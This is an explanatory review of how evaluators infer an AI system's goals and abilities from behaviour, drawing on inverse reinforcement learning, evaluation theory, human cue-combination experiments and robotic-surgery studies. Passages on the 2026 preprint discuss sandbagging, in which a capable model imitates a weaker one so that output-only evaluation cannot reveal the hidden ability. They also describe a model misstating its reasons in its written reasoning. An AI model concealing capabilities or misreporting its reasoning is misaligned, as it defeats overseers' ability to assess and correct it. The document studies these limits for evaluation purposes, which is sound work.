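Evaluators often want to know what a system is trying to achieve. *Inverse reinforcement learning* methods use an agent's behaviour to infer its *reward function*, a score for each action in each situation that represents what the agent wants. They usually assume that the agent chooses the best action, apart from random slips. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examined what an observer can infer without that assumption.

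We can model an agent as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward into a policy π, a complete rule for what the agent does in every situation, so p(R) = π. At best, unlimited testing would tell an observer exactly what π is. Suppose a woman always loses at chess to her nephew. The same policy could result from wanting to win and playing badly, wanting to lose and playing well, or moving out of habit with no interest in the result.

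These explanations fit equally well, and even complete knowledge of the behaviour doesn't exclude any other reward function. Any reward function R can be paired with a planner that produces π whatever reward it receives, and the pair matches the behaviour exactly. A machine that tries to help the agent could therefore do badly. Whatever it does, the observations allow some reward function under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

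Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They prove that in any reasonable programming language three empty explanations are close to the shortest possible:

- the agent wants nothing, and its planner produces π regardless;
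- the agent gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and its planner takes the highest immediate reward;
- the agent gets the negative of that reward, and its planner takes the lowest.

Any program that describes a planner and a reward that fit the behaviour also determines the policy π, and a few more lines turn π into one of the empty explanations. The empty explanations therefore can't be much longer than the best explanation available. Every explanation (p, R) also has a mirror image (−p, −R), an agent that wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way. The two minus signs cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and the program is hardly any longer. The proof doesn't depend on the agent being human, so it applies equally to an AI system.

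Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the empty ones. A reasonable explanation has to describe every bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number seems to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, and nobody has found a simple method for separating preferences from mistakes. A later post, *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, argues more briefly that biases and preferences together contain more information than the full policy, so an observer has to get the extra information from somewhere else.

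This part of the argument is vulnerable because an explanation can contain more information than the thing it explains and still be the shortest way to produce it. The laws of physics, for example, imply the results of experiments that nobody ran. No record of events contains those results, yet physicists still look for the simplest laws that fit the record. If a person's behaviour comes from wanting things and planning how to get them, the reasonable explanation might be the shortest program for that behaviour, and the empty ones might be slightly longer.

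Favoring shorter explanations does not rule out the mirror image. If it is three bits longer than the original, an observer who halves the probability for every extra bit will consider it eight times less likely. That is a small margin when the alternative is an agent that wants the opposite, and more data will never increase it because both explanations fit every possible observation.

An observer who has π can predict what the agent will do without knowing its goals, but only as long as the agent stays the same. If the woman takes chess lessons, she may start to win, lose more quickly, or carry on as before, depending on which explanation is right. A developer who makes a model more capable faces the same uncertainty. Real observers also know only part of π, and they use assumptions about goals to fill in the rest.

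People nevertheless judge each other's aims all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some beliefs, not learned from observation alone, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these beliefs normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, will be enough to infer an agent's goals. An evaluator could assume, for example, that a model which usually writes working code is trying to do so. But a wrong assumption will lead to wrong conclusions about goals. An observer who assumes that all mistakes are random will think an agent wants to do something that is actually a mistake it makes every time.

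### What the evaluator can tell apart

A system's outputs might also differ in ways its evaluator can't perceive. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) builds a theory of evaluation on this possibility. For any agent, whether a model or the person testing it, two inputs belong to the same group if the agent can't tell them apart. The full set of groups is the agent's *partition*. One partition is finer than another if it splits some of the other's groups and never combines inputs that the other separates. The theory's one axiom is that an agent's reply depends only on which group the input belongs to, so the agent gives the same reply to any two inputs it can't tell apart.

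Mahran illustrates the theory with marked homework, and a version with four inputs is enough to show how it works. Each input is a worked solution whose reasoning is either valid or flawed and whose final answer is either 3 or 8. The evaluator is a marker who reads only the final answer, and so can't tell a valid 3 from a flawed 3, or a valid 8 from a flawed 8. The marker gives four systems an *echo test*, sending each system an input and accepting any reply that looks the same as that input.

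| System | Inputs it can't tell apart | Result of the marker's echo test |
|---|---|---|
| Full reader | None | Can pass on all four |
| Answer reader | Valid 3 and flawed 3; valid 8 and flawed 8 | Can pass on all four |
| Answer reader that sees every 8 as a 3 | All four | Fails on two |
| Reasoning reader that sees every 8 as a 3 | Valid 3 and valid 8; flawed 3 and flawed 8 | Fails on two |

The full reader can hide its ability to judge reasoning by working out which of the marker's two groups an input belongs to and always replying with the valid solution that has the same answer. The answer reader can give exactly the same replies, so the two can't be distinguished by their outputs. Mahran proves more generally that a system whose partition is at least as fine as another agent's can ignore the extra differences and reproduce that agent's replies.

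A system that sees every 8 as a 3 can't hide this shortfall from a marker whose test includes both digits. It has to give the same reply to each, and no reply is correct for both, so it must get at least one wrong. A system that can tell the digits apart, however, can easily ignore the difference.

The echo test therefore establishes only a minimum for what a system can distinguish. Mahran proves that no other test this marker could grade would establish more about the system's partition, as long as every question has an acceptable reply. A marker who treated failure as a sign of concealment would do worse than chance here, because they would suspect both systems that misread the 8, although these are doing their best, and would not suspect a full reader that was hiding something.

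With a second marker who reads only the reasoning, the two markers together can tell all four inputs apart. A cooperative full reader can now prove that it is one by returning each solution with the right reasoning and the right answer, while the answer reader fails on two of the four. But a full reader that keeps imitating the answer reader fails on the same two, so the markers still can't tell whether a system that fails on them is hiding an ability or lacks it.

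A third marker who also reads only answers would not help the panel distinguish anything new. An extra observer increases what a panel can distinguish if and only if it can tell apart two inputs that all the existing members confuse. The theory leaves aside random errors, so several similar judges may still be worth having if their votes average those errors out.

Mahran applies the same reasoning to an evaluator who watches a system through several channels, such as its written reasoning, its answers and a log of its actions. Suppose the system can write anything in its reasoning but can't influence the other channels, and the evaluator checks that the channels are consistent. The system can then use its reasoning to hide only what every other channel misses. If the log records that the system deleted a file, the reasoning can misstate why but can't hide the deletion. Asking the system to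 explain itself in more detail doesn't add an independent channel.

The result about imitation applies directly to sandbagging. If a capable model reproduces a weaker model's replies exactly, on every input, no evaluator who sees only outputs can tell them apart, however perceptive the evaluator is. This is nearly true by definition, since the evaluator has the same evidence in both cases. Exact imitation requires the model to know how the weaker one behaves, including its characteristic mistakes, and to keep up the imitation for every question. Even when it slips, the evaluator learns only that it is not that particular weaker model. Reading the slip as concealment requires an assumption about how honest models behave. The theorem does not cover evaluators who can alter the model by fine-tuning it or adding noise to its weights. How well such methods work has to be measured in experiments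 on planted sandbagging.

The proofs are short and readers can check them, but they rest on strong idealisations. The axiom excludes any memory from one test question to the next. To be sure of catching a shortfall, the evaluator must try both members of a pair that the system confuses, and in practice nobody can try every pair. Random replies weaken the guarantee further, because a system might pass by luck. Mahran shows that the chance of passing on both members of a confused pair is at most one in four, or one in 1,024 if the evaluator tries each member five times.

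Language models raise a more awkward difficulty, because a system that can copy out its input separates every input from every other in the theory's sense. It therefore passes any echo test, whether or not it understands anything. Mahran acknowledges this and stresses that telling two problems apart is necessary but not sufficient for solving both. The result about exposed shortfalls hardly applies to a model that can copy its prompt. The result about imitation applies in principle, but it shows only that suitable replies exist, and the model may be unable to compute them.

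*What Lies Beyond Perception* is a single-author preprint from October 2026, and its predictions about experiments are untested. Its main conclusion is that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use, can't show from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability unless it assumes the model cooperates. This is right if "show" means "prove", but an evaluator with reason to think a model is incapable of a perfect imitation can still treat its failures as evidence of inability.

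### What behaviour can still rule out

Under certain assumptions, an agent's past behaviour limits what it will do in a new situation, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates by how much. The paper assumes that the agent behaves as if it had a model of cause and effect in its environment, and that it chooses the action this model predicts will give the highest utility. It also assumes that the observer can see that utility in the data, and that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the results of its actions are correct in the environment where people have observed it.

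These assumptions provide the information that Armstrong and Mindermann showed was missing. The observer knows what the agent wants and that it plans well, and is unsure only of what the agent believes about situations outside the data.

The paper's main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. The outcome Y is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. Blood pressure, Z, also affects the outcome, and 40% of patients have Z = 1. Among these patients, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. A hospital now wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug that fixes Z at 1, and wants to know which treatment the system will prefer.

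The data cover what happens to the 40% who had Z = 1 anyway. They don't show what would happen to the other 60% if a drug changed their blood pressure, and the system could believe anything about that. In the worst case for treatment 1, the system believes that it would fail for all of these patients and that treatment 0 would work for all of them. It then expects treatment 1 to succeed 40% of the time and treatment 0 to succeed 80% of the time (20% from the data plus the whole 60%). The difference is −0.4. In symbols, the observer can be sure that the system will reject treatment 0 only if

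P₁(Z = 1, Y = 1) + P₀(Z = 1, Y = 0) − 1 > 0,

where P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities that the observer has recorded under each treatment. Here the left side is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, so the observer can't rule out treatment 0. The corresponding figure for ruling out treatment 1 is 0 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so the observer can't rule that out either.

Bellot and colleagues confirm this by constructing two models of cause and effect that match all the data. In one, treatment 1 succeeds for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, the figures are 40% and 80%. Two systems, each with one of these models, would have behaved identically so far but would now choose different treatments. The data still narrow the range in which an observer can place the system's preference for treatment 1 over treatment 0, from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8.

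The inequality can also give a definite answer. If the success rates among patients with Z = 1 stay the same but 90% of patients have Z = 1, the left side is 0.9 + 0.45 − 1 = 0.35, so a system that meets the assumptions will certainly reject treatment 0. At these rates, the answer is definite whenever more than two thirds of patients have Z = 1. Behaviour is a good guide to a new situation if the old data already contain many cases like it, and the inequality specifies how many are needed. Observing the agent in several environments can tighten the bounds further.

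In practice, the assumptions will hold only approximately, and Bellot and colleagues work out how relaxing them changes the results. If the system's beliefs about the original environment may be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, the bounds of −0.4 and −0.8 widen to −0.55 and −0.88. If the system maximises utility imperfectly, ignoring small differences, the left side of the inequality must exceed some positive threshold instead of zero.

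They also show that the observer needs to know what has changed. If the system learns that something about blood pressure is different in the new environment, but not what, the observer can't rule out any decision from its past behaviour. Some questions about the system's beliefs stay open even when the environment doesn't change. For example, any behaviour is compatible with the system believing that a patient would have fared equally well as a member of another ethnic group, and also with it believing that the patient would have fared very differently. An observer can, however, use behaviour to put limits on how much harm the system believes its decisions cause.

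The assumption that the observer can observe the agent's goal is the hardest to justify for a model that might be sandbagging or pursuing some other hidden goal. Bellot and colleagues consider a medical system that has learned its own notion of health, which agrees with the recorded outcome at least 90% of the time when that outcome is good. The bounds are then −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the system's goal relates to the recorded outcome, both bounds are −1, the same as with no data.

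## Perception experiments: how people combine cues

An evaluator usually has several imperfect cues and must combine them into a single judgement. Psychologists have studied how people do this with their senses. In these experiments the researcher knows the right answer and can measure how reliable each cue is, which is seldom possible with an AI system. The best-known test of the standard model of cue integration is Marc Ernst and Martin Banks's 2002 experiment on sight and touch.

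### Judging a ridge by sight and touch

Ernst and Banks asked four adults to judge the height of a simulated ridge that was 55 mm tall on average. Participants saw the ridge as a three-dimensional pattern of dots in a mirror and felt it between finger and thumb, through two devices that pushed back as a solid object would. The simulation let Ernst and Banks set the seen height and the felt height separately, and make sight less reliable by moving the dots randomly nearer or further away. On each trial, participants examined two ridges in turn, for a second each, and chose the taller one.

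In one part of the experiment, people judged the ridges by sight alone or touch alone. Ernst and Banks measured a threshold for each sense, the difference in height at which people picked the taller ridge 84% of the time. The threshold for touch was about 0.085 of the ridge's height, or 4.7 mm. For sight it was 0.04 (2.2 mm) when the dots were clear and 0.2 (11 mm) with the most noise.

The model predicts from these figures what people will do with both senses. It takes the combined estimate to be a weighted average of the seen height and the felt height, with weights w_V and w_H that add up to 1 (H stands for haptic, the technical word for touch). If the errors of the two senses have variances σ_V² and σ_H² and are independent, the average has the variance w_V²σ_V² + w_H²σ_H². This is smallest when

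w_V = σ_H² / (σ_V² + σ_H²),

and the smallest possible variance is

σ_VH² = σ_V²σ_H² / (σ_V² + σ_H²).

*A Bayesian view on multimodal cue integration* (Ernst, 2006) states the rule more simply in terms of reliability, which is 1 divided by a cue's variance. Each cue's weight is its share of the total reliability, and the combined estimate's reliability equals that total. Thresholds are proportional to the standard deviation, σ, so they can replace it in both formulas.

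With clear dots, sight gets 0.085² / (0.04² + 0.085²), or about 82% of the weight. The combined threshold is about 0.036, slightly better than 0.04 for sight alone. With the most noise, sight's weight falls to about 15%, and the combined threshold is 0.078, slightly better than 0.085 for touch alone. Ernst gives the predicted weights as 78% and 16%. The difference is presumably because the thresholds used here are rounded.

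In the other part of the experiment, participants used both senses, and one of the two ridges could look up to 6 mm taller or shorter than it felt. According to the model, a ridge that looks 58 mm tall and feels 52 mm tall should seem about 56.9 mm tall when the dots are clear and about 52.9 mm tall when they are very noisy. The participants' judgements were close to the predictions at all four noise levels, and no participant noticed the conflicts between sight and touch. The noise level changed at random from trial to trial and participants got no feedback, so they must have adjusted the weights during the one second they had with each ridge.

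Ernst points out that a person could show the same average weights without combining the cues, by relying on sight in 82% of trials and on touch in the rest. But that person's threshold could never be lower than the threshold for the better sense alone. Ernst considers thresholds the stronger test, and the combined thresholds were also close to the predictions.

The model's weights are the best possible only if each cue is right on average, the cues' errors are independent, and both cues come from the same object. Because the weights depend only on how much each cue varies, a biased cue can make the combined estimate badly wrong. In a 1964 experiment by Irvin Rock and Jack Victor, people held a square while looking at it through a lens that made it look like a rectangle, and they perceived almost entirely the shape they saw. The lens had biased their vision without making it noisy. Repeating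 the measurement would not have revealed the error, since the lens would have distorted the shape in the same way each time.

### When combining hides a conflict

An observer who keeps only the average of two cues can no longer tell whether they agreed. If the observer weights both cues equally, a ridge that looks 58 mm tall and feels 52 mm tall would seem the same as one that looks and feels 55 mm tall. In *Combining sensory information*, Hillis, Ernst and colleagues (2002) tested whether people lose this information.

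Hospedales and Vijayakumar (2009) describe the task in *Multisensory Oddity Detection as Bayesian Inference*. Each trial had three objects, two of them identical, and the participant had to pick the odd one on any grounds. The odd object's two cues could differ from those of the identical pair in the same direction or in opposite directions. One version used sight and touch as cues to size. The other was purely visual, with texture and the difference between the two eyes' images as cues to the slant of a surface.

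When the two visual cues differed in opposite directions, people sometimes failed to pick out a surface they could have picked out from one of the cues alone. The effect was much weaker when one cue came from sight and the other from touch. Hillis and colleagues concluded that people cannot avoid fusing visual cues but keep some access to the separate signals from different senses.

The first half of that conclusion is too strong. If fusion were complete, people would miss a conflict of any size as long as the average matched the standard. Hospedales and Vijayakumar point out that participants missed only fairly small conflicts, even within vision, and conclude that the data show only a stronger tendency to fuse visual cues. Hillis and colleagues had themselves noted that participants in the size task frequently noticed the conflict and used it to find the odd object.

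In another of Ernst's experiments, participants partly fused sight and touch. They compared a ridge they both saw and felt with one they only saw or only felt, and had to ignore the sense they couldn't use for the second ridge. They couldn't ignore it entirely, but it influenced them less than complete fusion would predict.

Ernst suggests that the brain fuses cues strongly when the relation between them is stable. Touch and sight can become misaligned quickly, such as when someone picks up a tool, and the person needs the separate signals to notice this and adjust. The relation between two visual cues changes more slowly. An evaluator who expects the relation between cues to change, such as after a model is trained further, has a similar reason to record each cue separately. An overall score alone may be the same for a correct answer with incoherent reasoning as for a mediocre answer with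 mediocre reasoning.

### Deciding whether cues belong together

Averaging cues makes sense only if they are about the same thing. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) concluded that the mechanism for combining sight and touch is specialised for signals that coincide in space. Outside the laboratory, observers also have to infer which signals have a common cause.

*Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* (Körding, Beierholm and colleagues, 2007) uses Bayes' rule to model how an observer infers whether a sound and a flash have the same source. The observer starts with a prior probability that they do and updates it according to how far apart they seem to be. A large gap is unlikely if the source is the same, because one of the senses would have to be badly wrong. The observer then estimates where the sound would be if the source were shared and if it were not, and averages the two estimates,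 weighting each by the probability of that case.

Nineteen students saw a flash and heard a tone at the same moment, each from one of five positions up to 10° left or right of centre, and reported where each had come from. The flash influenced where they heard the tone, but much less than it would if people always fused the cues, and its influence shrank as the distance between flash and tone increased. The fitted model put the typical error at about 2.1° for sight and 9.2° for hearing, so constant fusion would give sight about 95% of the weight, and people would hear the tone almost exactly where they saw the flash.

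The average fitted prior probability of a common source was only 28%. With average values for all the model's parameters, an observer who sees a flash straight ahead and hears the tone in the same place should raise this to about 39%. If the tone seems to come from 10° away, the probability is about 31%, and at 20° it is about 14%. The observer therefore shifts gradually from combining the cues to separating them. The review *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* (2026) describes the same gradual change in experiments on sight and hearing more generally.

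Körding and colleagues also fitted two simpler models, one in which people always fuse the cues and one in which they never do. Both fitted the data worse, but the always-fuse model was much further off. Because the flash and tone were far apart in so many trials, ignoring one cue was a smaller mistake than treating both as evidence of a single location.

In a second set of data, from an earlier experiment by other researchers, participants pointed to a sound and reported whether it had the same source as a flash. When they reported separate sources, they pointed too far away from the flash. The causal inference model produces the same pattern. If the flash is 5° to the right of the sound and the observer mishears the sound as farther right, the two seem to coincide and the observer reports one source. The trials reported as separate sources are therefore mostly those in which the sound seemed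 too far left. Similarly, if an evaluator examines only cases in which two cues disagreed, errors in one direction will be more common than usual.

### How close people come to the best weighting

Later experiments have given mixed results. In *Reliability-Based Weighting of Visual and Vestibular Cues in Displacement Estimation* (2015), participants judged how far they had moved, and they weighted sight and the sense of balance much as the model predicts. At two of three levels of visual reliability, they were also significantly more precise with both cues than with the better cue alone. But *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* (2019) cites eight studies in which people gave one cue too much weight.

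*Suboptimal human multisensory cue combination* (Arnold, Petrie and colleagues, 2019) makes the most direct case against the model. Twenty people used sight, hearing or both to judge whether the second of two signals was to the left or right of the first. Arnold and colleagues had adjusted the signals so that the two senses were about equally reliable. Participants were right 69% of the time with both cues and 67% of the time with their better single cue, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, nine people compared rates of flicker and sound, and the corresponding figures were 75% and 73%.

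That comparison is biased against the model. Each participant in the first experiment did 240 trials of each kind. If a person's two senses were equally accurate, at 65% correct, choosing the higher of the two scores afterwards would add about 1.7 points by chance. This accounts for most of the difference between the average single-cue score, 65%, and the "best" score, 67%. If each cue alone gives 65%, the model predicts about 71% with both. The observed 69% is lower, but the experiment was too small to exclude 71%. The second experiment gave moderate evidence against the model's predictions.

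Arnold and colleagues have stronger evidence about weights. When the sound and the image pointed in opposite directions, 18 of the 20 participants in the first experiment favoured the image, although they were about equally good with either. How much they favoured it was unrelated to how well they did with each sense alone. They may have relied on a lifetime's experience that sight is better for judging location, although it was no better than hearing for these signals.

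They also fairly object that in the original ridge experiment, performance with both cues was clearly better than with the best single cue at only one of the four noise levels. Such an improvement is hard to show because, according to the formula, combining the cues should lower the threshold by only about 10% with clear dots and 8% with the noisiest ones. The reduction reaches 29% only when the cues are equally reliable. Ernst and Banks also did not compare their model with a simpler one in which people follow whichever signal is stronger on each trial. Arnold and colleagues calculate that for two equal cues that each give 75% correct answers, the weighted average would give 83% and the simpler rule 80%. It would take a large experiment to detect this difference.

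The results of *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements* (2025) fall between the two positions. Participants judged weights by sight and touch. As a group, they were more precise with both cues than with the better cue alone, but less precise than the model predicts. Adding the second cue made 24 participants more precise and 6 less precise.

Age also matters. Nardini (2010) found that people aged 12 or over combined two visual cues to slant as well as the model predicts, while younger children did not judge significantly better with two cues than with their best one. People may therefore need years of experience to combine even everyday cues well. An evaluator who has read model transcripts for a few months may not have learned how reliable each cue in them is.

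Some departures from the prediction may come from the model's inputs. The usual method measures each sense alone and assumes that it is equally reliable when both are in use. Liu, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference*, tested this with 15 people who each located flashes and sounds in 3,000 trials. They found evidence that the senses became noisier when people had to use both. Errors were also smallest straight ahead and grew towards the sides, whereas most models assume the same reliability everywhere. If a cue's reliability changes with the situation, an evaluator who measures it on one kind of task can't safely use the same weight on another.

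Together, these experiments support a weaker claim than the original one. People often shift towards the more reliable cue and usually benefit from a second one, but often by less than they could, and some people would do better to ignore one of the cues.

### Cues that share their errors

The formulas so far require independent errors, and mistakes about this can be costly. Let an observer average n equally reliable cues. Each has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two cues have a correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always the same. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. There are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) ordered pairs, each with a covariance of ρσ². Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the average:

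σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

When ρ is 0, the variance is σ²/n, and an estimate from five cues has a standard deviation of 0.45σ. When ρ is 0.8, the variance for five cues is 4.2σ²/5, and the standard deviation is 0.92σ. An observer who wrongly treats the five cues as independent therefore believes the estimate is about twice as precise as it is. Adding more cues hardly helps, because the variance never falls below ρσ², so the standard deviation stays above 0.89σ.

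Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, express the same effect as the number of independent sources that would be equally informative. For n cues that all have the same correlation ρ with each other, this number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). At a correlation of 0.8, five cues are as informative as about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more cues never raises this number above 1.25.

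A shared bias is worse. If every cue reads too high by the same amount b, so does their average, however many cues there are. Yet the observer's supposed margin of error shrinks with each added cue. The table shows how often a supposed 95% interval contains the true value if the errors follow a bell curve and the observer assumes the cues are independent and unbiased.

| Cues averaged | Standard deviation the observer assumes | True standard deviation if ρ = 0.8 | Intervals containing the truth if ρ = 0.8 | Intervals containing the truth if ρ = 0 but all cues share a bias of σ |
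|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ | 1.00σ | 95% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.71σ | 0.95σ | 86% | 71% |
| 5 | 0.45σ | 0.92σ | 66% | 39% |
| 20 | 0.22σ | 0.90σ | 37% | 0.6% |

An observer who knows the correlation can do better. Ernst notes that if two cues have strongly correlated errors and very different reliabilities, the less reliable one should get a negative weight. With the thresholds for touch and clear sight, touch would get a negative weight at any correlation above 0.47, because it would then exaggerate the error it shares with sight. If the ridge felt even taller than it looked, both senses would probably be reading too high, and the best estimate would be lower than either. But this correction depends on knowing the correlation accurately, and comparing the cues with each other cannot reveal a shared bias.

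### Several cues from one AI system

Nobody in these experiments judged an AI system. Applying the formula to one is an inference, not a finding about how evaluators behave.

A language model's answer may be fluent, state a level of confidence and come with an explanation. One system generates all three cues, so a single fault can affect them all, though an evaluator could easily count them as three separate reasons to believe the answer. For example, a model that has learned a false date may state it fluently and with high confidence, then base its explanation on it. If training has also made the model write fluently and confidently whether or not it is right, the cues share a bias that an evaluator can't detect from their agreement.

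In the ridge experiment, it made sense to combine the cues because they had a common cause, the ridge whose height people wanted to know. The three features of an answer also have a common cause, but it is the model, not the fact in question. We would therefore expect them to agree whether the answer was right or the model was consistently wrong.

Suppose an evaluator initially gives an answer a 50% chance of being right, and each of the three cues is three times as probable with a right answer as with a wrong one. If the cues are independent given whether the answer is right, their likelihood ratios multiply to 27, and the probability rises to 96%. If the second and third cues follow from the first, the combined ratio stays at 3, and the probability rises only to 75%. In that second case, an evaluator who assumes independence would expect one such answer in 28 to be wrong, when the real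 figure is one in four.

The true correlation is probably between these extremes, and the 0.8 in the earlier calculation is only an example. An evaluator with an answer key can estimate the correlation by checking whether the cues tend to mislead on the same questions. The three cues may also differ in value. An explanation can contain a step the evaluator can check, which makes it more than another sign of confidence. But people may also respond to features such as the explanation's length, and later experiments measure that effect directly.

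By the same formula, an independent check can help more than further cues from the model. Suppose the evaluator can run the code that a model wrote, or look up a fact in a source the model did not produce, and that this check has errors independent of the model's. Even if the check has a standard deviation of 1.5σ, compared with σ for each cue from the model, combining it with one of those cues gives a standard deviation of 0.83σ. With a correlation of 0.8 between the model's cues, no number of them alone would bring the standard deviation below 0.89σ.

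## Teleoperation studies: working without the missing sense

People in the perception experiments could usually combine two senses, but a surgeon who operates through a robot often has to work with one. The surgeon sits at a console, watches a three-dimensional picture from a camera inside the patient, and moves hand controls that steer the robot's instruments. Wong and Crowe (2023) note in *Visualisation ergonomics and robotic surgery* that the da Vinci robot, the most widely used kind, did not let surgeons feel how hard its instruments were pressing or pulling, although two newer systems did.

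Like a black-box evaluator, the surgeon can't directly observe the quantity that matters, in this case force, and has to infer it from its visible effects. The comparison is only an analogy, since the studies below are about surgery and robots, not about judging AI. It is useful because a researcher can put a sensor under the tissue, record the true force and check how accurate the operator's inferences are.

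### What the picture shows

*Visual cues of soft-tissue behaviour in minimal-invasive and robotic surgery* (Trute, Alijani and Erden, 2024) reviews the visual signs surgeons use to judge soft tissue. Tissue stretches when an instrument pulls it. When a grasper squeezes the bowel, it interrupts blood flow and the bowel turns a lighter red. Slack tissue reflects the camera's light in round spots, which become a sharp white line along the edge when the tissue is taut. Surgeons can also judge tension from the suture thread, because its colour stands out.

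Some forces have less visible effects, and the instrument hides the point where it touches the tissue. Trute and colleagues suggest that surgeons can judge a sideways pull more easily than a squeeze, which doesn't move the tissue in any particular direction. They also found no research on exactly how different tissues change colour when a surgeon handles them, though surgeons may have learned this from experience.

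### Showing force through another sense

Engineers can also measure the force and present it to the operator in a different form. In the early 1990s, Michael Massimino and Thomas Sheridan at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used sounds and vibrations to represent contact forces. In *Evaluating Lightweight Contact Feedback in Dual-Operator Collaborative Humanoid Teleoperation* (2026), Graves, Kong and colleagues conclude from the literature since then that such displays recover much of the benefit of real force feedback. Visual displays can help too. In *Evaluation of Haptic Feedback on Bimanually Teleoperated Laparoscopy for Endometriosis Surgery* (2018), Portolés Díez, Borghesan and colleagues cite an experiment in which operators tied knots with more consistent tension when a screen displayed the force.

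*Cutaneous Force Feedback as a Sensory Subtraction Technique in Haptics* (Prattichizzo, Pacchierotti and Rosati, 2011) compared four ways of conveying force in a simulated operation. Sixteen people used a handle to push a needle into soft tissue on a screen, and had to stop at an invisible barrier of the kind that might protect part of a patient's brain. In one condition, motors in the handle pushed back against the hand. In another, the handle was passive, and small motorised pads pressed on the thumb and index finger of the hand holding it. The third was the same, except that the pads pressed on the other hand. In the fourth, a horizontal bar on the screen showed the force.

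Participants overshot the barrier least when the handle pushed back, more with pads on the working hand, more still with pads on the other hand, and most with only the bar. All the differences were statistically significant. The bar and the pads represented the same force, so accuracy depended on the form of the signal as well as its content.

Part of the handle's advantage was that its push physically helped to stop the hand, apart from any information it gave. The push became a drawback when Prattichizzo and colleagues moved the barrier deeper without warning, because participants had been leaning against it and their hands lurched forward. A delay of 50 milliseconds between the needle and the handle was worse. It made the handle oscillate, and the ten people in that test overshot further with the handle than with either set of pads. A substitute can therefore be the better choice even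 when the original sense is available.

A substitute may also leave out detail that operators need. Kota, Reardon and Colgate (2026) write in *The Missing Touch* that operators who feel overall forces, but not the pattern of contact on the fingertip, behave in many ways like people with numbed fingertips, who grip too hard, drop things more often and rely more on sight. In one of their experiments, twelve people used a robot finger to try to press one of two buttons a centimetre apart without seeing them. They always felt the force on the robot's finger. In different conditions, a pad under their own fingertip stayed flat, rose all at once on contact, rose in one or both halves, or reproduced the pattern of contact with 32 tiny domes.

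Without the pad, participants developed strategies such as pressing in one place after another until they hit the right button. Any signal from the pad made them faster, and they were not significantly faster with the 32 domes than with the simplest signal. But with the domes, they overshot less and reversed direction less often than in any other condition, and they moved more as they did with a bare finger. A researcher who recorded only completion times would have judged the simplest signal nearly as good as the domes. In a second task, rolling a peg, participants were also fastest with the domes.

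### Do experienced surgeons need touch?

Surgeons disagree about how much they lose without touch. Portolés Díez and colleagues report that some highly experienced robotic surgeons consider it unnecessary if they have a good three-dimensional picture. Wong and Crowe describe experienced surgeons who feel a kind of imitation touch while they watch tissue deform. Laga Boul-Atarass, Rubio Manzanares Dorado and colleagues (2025), in *Role of haptic feedback technologies and novel engineering developments for surgical training*, cite studies in which experienced surgeons trained without touch and did about as well, because they had learned visual cues to replace it.

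Some surgeons who treat endometriosis, a disease in which tissue from the uterus grows outside it, take the opposite view. Portolés Díez and colleagues believe that nobody can perform this surgery reliably without feeling the tension in the tissue. Laga Boul-Atarass and colleagues point out that surgeons use touch to find structures they can't see and to recognise diseased tissue by its stiffness.

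Wong and Crowe describe an experiment by Meccariello and colleagues that bears on this dispute. Twenty-five surgeons, working without touch, judged the thickness of artificial membranes and which quarter of a membrane contained a metal clip. Experts did significantly better overall. 67% of them chose the right quarter for the clip, compared with 37% of the non-experts. Guessing would give 25%. If every surgeon who couldn't tell guessed at random, about 56% of the experts and 16% of the non-experts located the clip without guessing. Experience seems to have helped, but a third of the experts still chose the wrong quarter. With only 25 surgeons, a few different answers would change these percentages considerably.

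*The benefits of haptic feedback in robot assisted surgery and their moderators* (Bergholz, Ferle and Weber, 2023) combines 56 studies, with 768 participants, that compared people's work on surgical robots with and without artificial touch. It leaves out displays that turn force into pictures or sounds, so its results indicate how much operators lose when they have to rely on the camera.

Hedges' g measures each benefit as the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. If g is 0.83 and the results follow a bell curve, the average participant with touch does better than about 80% of participants without it.

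| Benefit of restoring touch (Hedges' g) | All participants | No surgical training | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less force applied | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.15 (10 results) |
| Less time taken | 0.83 | 1.21 | −0.24 | 0.38 (7 results) |
| Greater accuracy | 1.50 | 1.87 | 1.20 | 2.78 (2 results) |

Novices had medical training but at most a year's practice in the procedure, while experts had several years. For experts, the benefit of touch on force was 0.15, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and so supports those who say they can manage by sight. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.47, so a moderate benefit is still possible. Experts also became more accurate with touch, although only two results support this. Novices used less force with touch, which counts against a claim, cited by Bergholz and colleagues, that even beginners can make up for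 its absence by sight.

The benefit also depended on the task. For force, it was largest when operators steered catheters through blood vessels (1.72). There the surgeon sees only a poor image, such as an X-ray, and a force well below one newton (about the weight of an apple) can puncture the vessel. For cutting tissue, the benefit was only 0.16 and not significant.

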